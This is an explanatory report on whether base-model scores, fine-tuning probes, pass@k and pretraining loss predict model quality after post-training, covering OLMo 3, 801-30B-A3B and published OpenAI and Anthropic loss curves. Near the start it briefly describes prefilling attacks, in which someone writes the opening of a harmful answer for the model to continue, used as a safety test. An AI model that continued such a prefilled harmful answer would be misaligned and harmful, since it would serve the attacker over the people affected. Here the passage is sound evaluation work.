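Wen and colleagues tested whether their prompts could identify a better starting point for post-training. They picked two OLMo 3 32B checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly. Both then went through the same two courses of training:

| Training | Test afterwards | 4.5 trillion | 4.9 trillion |
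|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, by SFT | GPQA (science questions) | 36.3% | 29.8% |
| General, including 1,000 safety examples | Resistance to prefilling attacks | 53% | 21% |

In a prefilling attack, someone writes the opening words of a harmful answer and has the model continue it. The earlier checkpoint also did better on both tests than the final checkpoints of pretraining and midtraining, although those later checkpoints did better on tasks like those in the post-training data. If this result holds up, developers who always start post-training from the last checkpoint may be losing some generality and safety.

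Neither model did very well on GPQA, where guessing would score 25 per cent, and the 6.5-point difference between them may be due to chance. The benchmark has versions with 198, 448 and 546 questions, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents. If each model answered every question once, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference would be about 9 points with the smallest version and 6 with the largest. Comparing the models question by question might narrow the margin, but random variation between post-training runs would widen it. The gap in resistance to attacks is much larger and would be harder to attribute to chance.

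Even if both differences are real, two checkpoints can't show that the prompts predicted them, because the checkpoints also differ in other ways, including how long they were trained. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that a model with 1 billion parameters did over 2 per cent worse after fine-tuning when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. Longer training can't easily explain all of Wen's result, since going from 4.5 to 4.9 trillion tokens is a much smaller increase. Wen and colleagues also tried a few more checkpoints near the original two, and the one at 4.5 trillion was still the best.

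Fine-tuning runs give reason for caution about picking checkpoints at all. The developers in *What Broke & Why* (2026) chose checkpoints during RL using a 36-question test, and the best scores fell by 7 to 11 points when they used 500 questions. Wen and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by choosing with one set of tests and measuring with another. But Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also kept the two separate and gained almost nothing. In 60 mathematical fine-tuning runs, the checkpoint with the best accuracy on about 300 questions scored 0.01 points higher on new questions than the last checkpoint, give or take about a third of a point. The best and worst checkpoints in a run typically differed by 3.5 points, so the choice mattered, but the selection test didn't reliably identify the better ones.

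Wen and colleagues had no more success with measurements from inside the model. They tried several measures of how complex a checkpoint's internal activity is, on the theory that simpler solutions generalise better. The average correlations with performance on their tests ranged from 0.35 to 0.56 in magnitude. Because they had picked the best layer for each measure, even random numbers would have given a correlation of about 0.4.

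A proper test of the prompts would choose perhaps 20 checkpoints in advance, give them all the same post-training, and compare their order before and after. With 20 checkpoints, a rank correlation stronger than about 0.45, positive or negative, would arise by chance one time in 20. Such a test is expensive for a 32B model but feasible. The 801-30B-A3B team ran SFT on 23 of its pretraining checkpoints to see whether their base scores had ranked them correctly.

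## 801-30B-A3B: checkpoint rankings before and after fine-tuning

Base scores only roughly predict how the checkpoints of 801-30B-A3B rank after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *No Second Run* reports that the rank correlation between scores before and after SFT was 0.796 for 13 checkpoints from the first 7 trillion tokens of pretraining, and 0.438 for 10 checkpoints from the next 4.5 trillion. The team wanted a base model that would do well after post-training, whatever it scored beforehand.

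The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token. The newly formed team trained it on 11.8 trillion tokens in three months.

### Fine-tuning as a test

To test a checkpoint, the team fine-tuned a copy of it on 6.33 billion tokens, about 0.05 per cent of the number used in the full pretraining run. Mathematics, science and code made up about 2 billion tokens each, and the rest taught the model to follow instructions. The team then averaged its scores on 13 benchmarks, including competition mathematics and programming. Brief fine-tuning like this can bring out abilities that a base model has but doesn't show because it answers in the wrong format.

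To check that its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was good enough, the team applied it to the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The resulting model beat the developer's own post-trained version on 10 of the 13 benchmarks, so the SFT data are strong. The team hasn't yet done any RL on 801-30B-A3B, so it is still unknown whether SFT ranks checkpoints in the same order as full post-training would.

The ranking may also depend on the fine-tuning data. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes SFT on checkpoints from different points in a pretraining run, with five seeds. The longer the pretraining, the more the model's behaviour depended on which of two SFT datasets the researchers used. Chatbots made from late checkpoints won nearly half of their comparisons with the one made from the final checkpoint, so testing only conversation would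 have shown little benefit from the last part of that run.

### What the correlations are worth

The 801-30B-A3B team lists both scores for every checkpoint, which allows some further calculations. It also gave the same SFT data to its final model and five other base models:

| Models compared | Number | Range of base scores | Correlation of SFT score with base score | Correlation of SFT score with training step |
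|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group of checkpoints | 13 | 2.7 points | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Last six of the first group | 6 | 0.7 points | −0.55 | 0.90 |
| Second group of checkpoints | 10 | 1.2 points | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| 801-30B-A3B and five other base models | 6 | 20.9 points | 1.00 | – |

When base scores were far apart, as they were for the six different models, SFT left the order unchanged. Within a single run, the scores were close together. A narrow spread lowers a correlation because random error accounts for more of the differences between scores. Suppose a score measures ability with a typical error of 0.5 points. If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 2 points, scores and abilities correlate at 0.97. If the standard deviation is 0.3 points, the correlation drops to 0.51, although the test is just as accurate.

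The 0.438 correlation is also uncertain because it comes from only ten checkpoints. Two unrelated orderings of ten items would have a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in five. In the first group, most of the 0.796 comes from the gap between early and late checkpoints, since the last six rank above the first seven both before and after SFT. Among those last six the correlation is negative, though six checkpoints are too few to conclude that a high base score predicts a low score after SFT.

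The right-hand column shows that the number of training steps alone ranked the checkpoints almost perfectly, so the base scores added little to what the team already knew. Picking the checkpoint with the highest base score in each group, instead of the latest one, would have lowered the score after SFT by 0.6 points in the first group and 1.1 in the second.

The team ran SFT only once per checkpoint, so a small difference, such as the 0.24 points between steps 138,000 and 159,000, could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the steady rise in scores over training.

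Some of the disagreement between base and SFT rankings probably comes from using different tests. The base average covers 22 benchmarks, including seven in a commonsense category that the SFT average leaves out. The choice of tests clearly mattered for the six different models. On five other tests after SFT, covering long documents, factual knowledge and learning from context, the correlation with the base average was only 0.6, and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning fell from third place to last.

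Base scores can even fall when scores after SFT rise. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, continued the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. Its average on commonsense and science questions fell, but after SFT its score on GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of GSM8K, rose from 6 to 19 per cent. *The Magic Correlations* also reports that pretraining results vary widely in how reliably they predict results after SFT.

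### Long stretches with flat scores

The team found two stretches in which base scores stood still while scores after SFT kept rising:

| Tokens | Base score at start and end | SFT score at start and end | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 to 7 trillion | 60.96, 60.76 | 65.34, 66.83 | Two epochs |
| 8.1 to 11.5 trillion | 64.59, 65.21 | 70.54, 72.93 | One epoch |

Together these stretches cover more than half of the run. A team that looked only at base scores might have stopped early or changed a recipe that was still working. But the gains after SFT are small for that much training, at 1.5 points over 2.9 trillion tokens and 2.4 points over 3.4 trillion.

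In a mixture of experts, a router divides the tokens among many small networks. The team also tracked how unevenly it did so in each layer. In layer 15, the imbalance grew sharply between 2.2 and 6 trillion training tokens, while base scores were still improving, and the scores then flattened. The team suggests that the imbalance could be an early warning of saturation. But scores after SFT rose for most of the same period, so the model was still learning something useful. And a single run can't show whether the imbalance caused the plateau.

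The first plateau ended when the team changed the training data after 7 trillion tokens, cutting the share of web text from 48 to 23 per cent and using more papers, books, and questions with answers. Within 15,000 steps the base score rose from 60.76 to 64.05, which nobody could have predicted by extending the flat curve.

An even larger gain came from the last two stages, which used only 300 billion tokens, about 2.5 per cent of the total. These stages extended the length of text the model can handle from 4,096 tokens to 262,144 and added transcripts of AI agents at work. After fine-tuning on the same data, the final model averaged 81.34, which was 8.4 points higher than the last of the 23 checkpoints (72.93). Differences in how the team ran the tests may explain part of the gap, but extending the trend in SFT scores would have predicted a gain of only about 0.2 points from 300 billion more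 tokens. Although fine-tuning a checkpoint can reveal what it has already learned, it can't predict the effect of a later stage with different data.

### How fast a model learns from fine-tuning

A single score after SFT also depends on when the fine-tuning stops. The team therefore tested models at several points during SFT and fitted this curve:

s(N) = b + k log₁₀(N/N₀)

Here N is the amount of fine-tuning data so far and N₀ is the amount at the first test. The constant b is the fitted score at that first test, and k is the number of points gained for every tenfold increase in data. Rearranging the formula gives the amount of data needed to reach a target score s*:

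N* = N₀ × 10^((s* − b)/k)

Suppose one model has b = 40 and k = 10, another has b = 35 and k = 15, and the target is 60:

| Model | Score at N₀ | Score at 10N₀ | Score at 100N₀ | Data needed to reach 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 40, k = 10 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 100N₀ |
| b = 35, k = 15 | 35 | 50 | 65 | About 46N₀ |

The second model starts five points behind but reaches the target with less than half the data. Someone who compared the two before 10N₀ would have picked the first model.

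On BFCL, a test of whether a model can call software functions correctly, 801-30B-A3B started behind Qwen3-30B-A3B but finished ahead. After 55 steps of fine-tuning, 801-30B-A3B scored 31.32 and Qwen3 scored 40.04. But 801-30B-A3B gained 8.62 points per tenfold increase in training, compared with 3.33 for Qwen3, and led from step 697 onward. The final scores were 48.65 for 801-30B-A3B and 46.26 for Qwen3.

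The straight line is only an approximation. If both lines began at the models' first scores, these slopes would make them cross at around step 2,400, far later than the models' scores did. A score also can't rise above 100, so its growth has to slow eventually. Small errors in k also change the estimate of the data needed a lot. In the example above, a slope of 14 instead of 15 would raise it from 46N₀ to 61N₀.

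The formula works worst for models that start at zero. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests the ability to repair real software, Qwen3 scored zero in its first three evaluations and 8.76 after 1,922 steps. The early zeros lower its fitted slope, as they would for any ability that takes time to appear. 801-30B-A3B scored 26.95 in its first evaluation and 43.37 at step 1,922. Its pretraining data included more than 100 billion tokens of agents working on software changes, so its high first score isn't surprising. The team has used these curves only to compare different models, and leaves applying them to checkpoints from one run for future work.

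### Choosing the test format and reading the answers

A base model's score can change with the format of the question. For HumanEval, the team either had the model continue an unfinished program or gave it an instruction, sometimes with the first line already written. The highest-scoring format changed during training, so a score from a single format might rise or fall only because the model handled that format better or worse. The team tested each checkpoint in every available format and took the highest score for each benchmark.

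Taking the best score across formats makes sense for estimating what a model can do, but it favours lucky results. If a model has the same true score in three formats and each result varies independently by about 2 points, the best of the three will be about 1.7 points too high on average. The comparison between checkpoints is fair only if the team uses the same number of formats for each.

Given only the word "deepseek", one pilot model produced what looked like a secret access key, then repeated a block of network settings until it reached the length limit. Given only a heading for a new example, it kept producing nearly identical division problems, each with the same four-step solution.

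AI agents helped the team trace these answers to their sources. The agents turned each pattern into a search, ran it over all 1,053 subsets of the training data, and inspected the processing stages that had produced the matches. People decided which problems to investigate first and approved the repairs. The access key came from poorly cleaned configuration files among the code. The division problems came from a question-generating program whose instructions didn't vary enough.

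An average over 22 benchmarks would be very unlikely to reveal either fault. But the team fixed many other parts of the recipe along with the data, so nobody knows how much the data fixes improved the final model.

### Why a checkpoint from the middle of a run falls short

All 23 checkpoints were saved while the learning rate was constant, so they can be compared fairly with one another. They are less suitable for predicting how well a finished model will perform, because at a high learning rate each batch keeps pushing the weights around a good solution instead of letting them settle.

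Qi and colleagues measured the shortfall. They trained separate 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate fully each time. They then took checkpoints at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run and gave all four models the same SFT:

| Model | Base score | Easiest MATH problems, pass@16 after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, full run | 46.43 | 17.85% |
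| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint | 46.07 | 11.44% |
| 40 billion tokens, full run | 49.38 | 17.96% |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint | 49.06 | 9.38% |

The base scores differed by only a third of a point, but after SFT the checkpoints solved far fewer problems than the shorter runs. Chance may explain some of the difference, since the checkpoint with 40 billion tokens did worse than the one with 20 billion. Either way, using checkpoints from a long run in place of shorter runs will probably underestimate what the shorter runs would achieve.

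Averaging the weights of several checkpoints, as the OLMo 3 team did, can correct part of this. Near a good solution, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from it. If four checkpoints have independent random errors, averaging them halves the typical distance and so removes about three quarters of the extra loss. The benefit is smaller in practice because checkpoints saved close together share some errors. If they are saved too far apart, the average includes outdated weights.

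### Higher loss before SFT, better scores after it

Lowering the learning rate improves the base model, but it may make the model harder to fine-tune. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared a constant learning rate with several schedules that lower it. The figures show how the constant rate did against the best of the other schedules on each measure:

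| Model | Loss before SFT | Benchmark average before SFT | Benchmark average after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.071 higher | 1.7 points lower | 0.3 points higher |
| 8B | 0.127 higher | 0.8 points lower | 1.1 points higher |
| 1B with midtraining | 0.062 higher | 0.1 points lower | 0.8 points higher |
| 8B with midtraining | 0.102 higher | 2.1 points lower | 1.1 points higher |
| 1B trained on 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 higher | 1.5 points lower | 0.7 points higher |

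A loss 0.127 higher means the model assigns the right token about 12 per cent less probability, on a geometric average. The constant rate was clearly worse by that measure, but it did better after SFT in all five comparisons.

Yano and colleagues explain this by how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. They measure sharpness as the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. For a small change of size d in a weight with second derivative h, the loss rises by about ½hd², so tripling the sharpness triples the rise in loss from the same change. Schedules that lowered the learning rate ended with about two to three times the sharpness of the constant rate. Across the seven schedules tried on the 1B model, sharpness had a correlation of −0.71 with scores after SFT. Seven schedules are a small sample, but the result is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning does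 less damage to what a model has already learned when sharpness is lower.

The results from Yano and colleagues seem to conflict with those from Qi and colleagues, whose checkpoints also had a high learning rate but did worse after SFT. The fine-tuning may explain the difference, since Yano and colleagues tried a wide range of SFT learning rates for each model and kept the best, while Qi and colleagues gave every model one epoch on 100,000 examples. The tests also differed, and Qi and colleagues used mathematics problems that their models could rarely solve. The results from Yano and colleagues are more convincing because they cover two model sizes and several kinds of training, but the gains are only about a point.

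*Neural Thickets* (2026) also examines the weights around a finished base model, by changing them at random. It tested 1,000 random changes to each of several Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on reasoning tasks. In larger models, more of the changes improved performance, and different changes helped with different tasks. The share of helpful changes might therefore indicate how easily post-training can improve a model. So far, the evidence compares models of different sizes, which base scores can already tell apart. The measure would be more useful if it could distinguish between two checkpoints with the same score.

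### From fine-tuning to RL

A good score after SFT doesn't guarantee a good result after RL. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* gives many counterexamples. High SFT scores can come from training on simple or uniform data, and some models with better SFT scores did much worse after RL than a base model that had skipped SFT.

An SFT probe can miss differences between checkpoints that appear after further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained model and gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining. After the same SFT, the copies scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusals and general ability. Their results then differed widely after the same further training, with either DPO or RL.

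The way RL works helps explain such results. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training favours those that did better than the group's average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, there is nothing to favour. Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, give the expected variation within a group. If each attempt earns one point or none, p is the chance of success and g is the number of attempts, it is

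p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

With eight attempts, this is 0.22 when p is 0.5 but 0.009 when p is 0.01. At that 1 per cent success rate, all eight attempts fail about 92 per cent of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

Long SFT can make a model's attempts too similar, which leaves RL with little to compare. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter coding model for different lengths of time, then applied RL, with three seeds. As SFT got longer, the best pass@10 during RL fell from 0.806 to 0.481. Models with a higher pass@1 before RL tended to do worse after it, so the model with the best SFT score would have been one of the worst starting points for RL.

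### Counting rare successes before RL

Pass@k may be a better guide to RL because it counts problems the model can solve only occasionally. Two invented models, each tested on the same two problems, show how it can disagree with other measures:

| Model | Chance of solving each problem | Average loss on the right answer | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 10% | 2.3 | 10% | 97% |
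| B | 50%, 2% | 2.3 | 26% | 74% |

The models are indistinguishable by loss, and B has the higher pass@1. But with 32 attempts per problem, A will almost always solve both problems at least once, which gives RL a success to reward on each, while B will fail all 32 attempts at the harder problem about half the time.

*The Coverage Principle* gives a theoretical version of this argument. It uses "coverage" to mean how much probability a model puts on good answers, and treats adequate coverage as necessary and sufficient for certain post-training methods to succeed. It also proves that coverage can improve faster than the loss, because coverage doesn't depend on text length in the same way.

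Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested pass@k on real checkpoints in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to copies saved along the way. RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 per cent for the copy saved after 4 billion tokens. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k after it, on both GSM8K and MATH.

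That doesn't prove that pass@k is a better predictor than the alternatives. Later checkpoints had seen more text, so the number of training tokens might have ranked them just as well, as it did for 801-30B-A3B. Pass@k was also related to the score after RL rather than the gain from RL, and a model can score high afterward simply because it scored high before. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same data started with higher MATH scores than the smaller model but gained no more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining did increase its gain. Chance also affected the outcome, since some RL runs that started from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and the main results leave those runs out.

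A low pass@k also doesn't set a fixed limit on what RL can achieve. Bansal and colleagues found that RL applied directly to base checkpoints raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while RL after SFT raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. Qi and colleagues similarly found that when RL followed SFT, pass@16 fell beyond four epochs of RL even as the share of correct attempts kept rising. Whether RL adds new solutions or mainly makes existing ones more reliable therefore seems to depend on the training before it.

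Forecasts are much weaker for individual problems than for averages. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined 18 post-training runs from two small base models on up to 1,532 competition mathematics problems. Among rarely solved problems, separate runs from the same base model largely improved on the same ones. Together, the base model's success rate, the probability it gave to a correct solution and a larger model's success rate explained only 30 per cent of the predictable variation in gains for one base model and 24 per cent for the other. The gains of a single model that had already been through post-training predicted a new run's gains better.

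That is useful for a developer who can post-train the same base model several times, but not for one who needs a forecast during pretraining. The two base models' gains correlated at only 0.25 across problems, so one model's results are weak predictors of which problems another will learn to solve.

Pretraining loss may still predict average results after RL when the data and training recipe stay the same. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with chess, where the researchers could control all the data. They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on artificial examples of reasoning about moves, and applied RL on chess puzzles. For a given amount of RL compute, pretraining loss predicted final performance well. Chess is much narrower than language, and none of the models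 was large. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published loss curves for far larger models.

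## OpenAI and Anthropic: pretraining loss against the capability of released models

GPT-4o and o3, which OpenAI released eleven months apart, have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 is far more capable. Outsiders could make this comparison only in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that companies normally keep private. OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that loss should become a shared measure of progress, and released the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

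### Two curves measured on private code

Both companies measured loss on code from their own codebases. OpenAI used a fixed held-out set and calls the result "log-perplexity", which is the same quantity as loss, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level:

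| Loss | Average probability of the right token | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | 45% or more | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solving long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | About 50% | Unknown |

The probabilities are geometric averages, calculated as e^(−loss). The average probability of the right token rises by only ten percentage points from a chatbot to a model that solves open problems.

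Anthropic's curve also falls over time. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss.

Developers measure loss on existing code, so the model can't write anything before predicting. Pachocki's post and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) both note that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, therefore doesn't lower perplexity. Such reasoning can still make the model much better at solving problems.

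OpenAI's chart plots loss against release date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute instead. OpenAI based its 2023 forecast of GPT-4's loss on the model's training compute, but a curve over time mixes the effects of larger runs with those of better methods and data. Extending that curve to forecast future losses requires assuming that the company will keep finding improvements at the same rate.

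### The same code, split into different tokens

These curves don't show which company's models predict text better, partly because each company uses its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

Suppose a tokenizer treats "codebase" as a single token, and a model gives it a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.61. Another tokenizer splits the word into "code" and "base", and a second model gives them probabilities of 0.25 and 0.8. These multiply to 0.2, so both models predicted the word equally well. But the second model's average loss per token is only 0.80, because the same total loss is divided by two tokens.

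The same thing happens over a whole file. Take 1,000 bytes of code to which two models give exactly the same total probability:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss on the file | 270 | 270 |
| Number of tokens | 300 | 390 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Bits per byte | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Models A and B predict text equally well, but by loss per token, model A is close to GPT-4o, while model B has already reached the range in which Pachocki expects new abilities. The real case is similar because Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, according to Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. A naive comparison would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit.

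Converting to bits per byte corrects for different tokenizers but not for different text. One company's code may be more repetitive than the other's. A fair comparison also needs the same held-out text, and even then differences in training data can favour one model, as they did for the models trained on C4.

oaoage reports that, for Kaplan, only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, since each company used its own code. Slopes need some care too. If models A and B both cut their total loss by 10 per cent, A's loss per token falls by 0.09 and B's by only 0.07. Percentage changes would avoid this, provided that neither company changed its tokenizer along the way.

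### An index built from many benchmarks

Testing whether loss predicts capability also requires a measure of what released models can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single benchmark can't cover the whole period, because weak models all score near zero on a hard test and strong models all score near 100 per cent on an easy one.

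The index uses a statistical model in which a score depends on the gap between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A program finds the values of all three that best fit the known scores. Two models can then get comparable ratings without having scores on the same benchmarks, as long as scores from enough other models link those benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

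On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model rated 127 would score 21 per cent and one rated 149 would score 71 per cent. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and the same steepness, they would score 4 and 25 per cent.

The highest rating on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 6 points a year among models without reasoning training, according to Epoch AI, and by 14 points a year once reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The ECI rates models after post-training, and a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before answering. The index therefore measures final capability much more closely than loss does, though it covers only the abilities its benchmarks test.

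### GPT-4o, o3 and an attempt to predict the index

oaoage gives the losses and index scores from Kaplan's comparison. It labels the index AECI, apparently Anthropic's version of the ECI, and the scores differ slightly from those that Epoch AI publishes:

| Model | Loss | Score, from oaoage | Score, from Epoch AI | Epoch's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
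| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 22 points in Kaplan's comparison and 18 in Epoch's. Either gap is more than a year of progress at the frontier. Ranking the four models by loss also gives the wrong order, since GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below both o1 and o3, and Epoch's intervals don't overlap.

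Epoch rates the original GPT-4 at 126.2, and its loss was about 0.91. A straight line relating loss to score, drawn through GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, predicts 128.2 for GPT-4o, which is almost exactly right. The same line predicts 128.9 for o3, which is 18 points too low. The close match for GPT-4o is partly luck, since the interval for GPT-4's score alone runs from 120.8 to 130.1. The line also predicts 99 for GPT-3.5, but Epoch rates the June 2023 version at 113. Still, among these few models without reasoning training, those with lower loss have higher scores.

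GPT-4o, o1 and o3 probably have equal losses because they started from roughly the same base model. AI Futures Project's best guess, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, is that OpenAI made its reasoning models by training existing base models with RL on automatically graded problems and fine-tuning them on high-quality data. Much of the gain in capability came from RL, as Lorica (2026) also concludes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The figures can't separate the effect of RL from that of other post-training or of the extra tokens that o3 uses for each answer.

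Anthropic's models show a smaller effect of the same kind. The three Claude Sonnet models with nearly equal loss scored 130, 133 and 140 in Kaplan's comparison. The effect at OpenAI was larger still over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Epoch's rating rose by 27 points over the same period.

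None of this contradicts the controlled studies in which equal loss meant equal ability, because those studies compared models before post-training or post-trained them all the same way. Kaplan makes a similar distinction, calling loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and noting that it doesn't depend on the RL that follows. A developer can use loss to choose a base model, but needs some other measurement, such as rare successes before RL, to judge what RL will add.

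### A faster fall since February 2026

OpenAI's losses fell slowly for years, then started to drop quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the 13 published losses, joined at the point that gave the best fit. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the losses fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

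The average probability of the right token would grow by about 2 per cent a year at the earlier rate and by 17 per cent at the later rate. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier rate and about five months at the later one. The later rate can't last indefinitely, because it would bring the loss from 0.76 to zero in under five years, and some of the text will always be unpredictable.

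The factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work, gives a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The loss also fell unevenly during the slow period before 2026. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered it by 0.08, more than three and a half years' worth of progress at the fitted rate, and it then stayed nearly flat for a long time.

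That flat stretch suggests an ordinary explanation, which gw (2026) gives in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together at once. If gw is right, the steep section partly reflects a backlog of improvements, and extending it would overestimate future progress. gw doesn't claim to know this, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

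Anthropic's curve gives some support to the idea that OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026 because the company was catching up. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also fell faster that year, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Anthropic would therefore have had less to catch up on.

### Why the index did not speed up sevenfold

Epoch's capability ratings show no sevenfold acceleration to match the one in loss. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, is rated 153.3, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, is rated 161.1. That gain of 7.8 points in seven months is about 13 points a year, close to the earlier trend of 14. Both ratings are uncertain by a few points, so ability may have accelerated modestly, but a sevenfold acceleration would have added more than 50 points in those seven months.

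METR found the same thing with the ECI and with an index of its own. In a research note that Techkoll summarises, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, as well as in how well they predict each one. If a model solves a problem on 10 per cent of its attempts, and RL teaches it to make ten independent attempts and recognise a correct answer, its success rate rises to 65 per cent while its loss stays the same. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this way before 2026, and more through pretraining since then. Together, the two kinds of progress could produce a fairly steady trend in the index. METR presents this as a hypothesis.

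Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score nearly doubled in April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models. OpenAI's loss was barely changing at the time. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short notes begun in 2024, that this speed-up was specific to OpenAI and that Anthropic had a similar one, also roughly a doubling, in late 2025. At OpenAI, ECI growth sped up about two years before the loss began improving faster, so a change in one would not have been a good guide to when the other would change.

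### Could the break come from the measurement?

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI says the held-out dataset is small.

A small dataset is probably not enough to create the break, because all the models were tested on the same text and an unusually difficult file would raise all their losses together. A small dataset could still exaggerate the change if the newer models happened to be especially good at the kind of code it contains.

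Tokenizers are another possible cause. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer needed 5 per cent fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 on the old scale. That would be an improvement of about 0.05 over GPT-4, while the chart shows almost none. The missing correction would make the early part of the curve look too flat and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. It wouldn't explain the steep fall itself unless the tokenizer changed again.

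Ord also raised the problem that recent models train on more code, which could lower their loss on code without making them better in general. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov), Vladimir Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open reasoning models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all more recent than the models' training data, and corrected for the models' tokenizers. The three measures agreed closely, and his main result was about the same with each.

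This makes Ord's objection less likely to matter, but Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's models. If OpenAI shifted its training data toward code in early 2026, its curve could still bend for that reason. Publishing the same 13 losses measured on ordinary prose would test this.

### Does lower loss bring new abilities?

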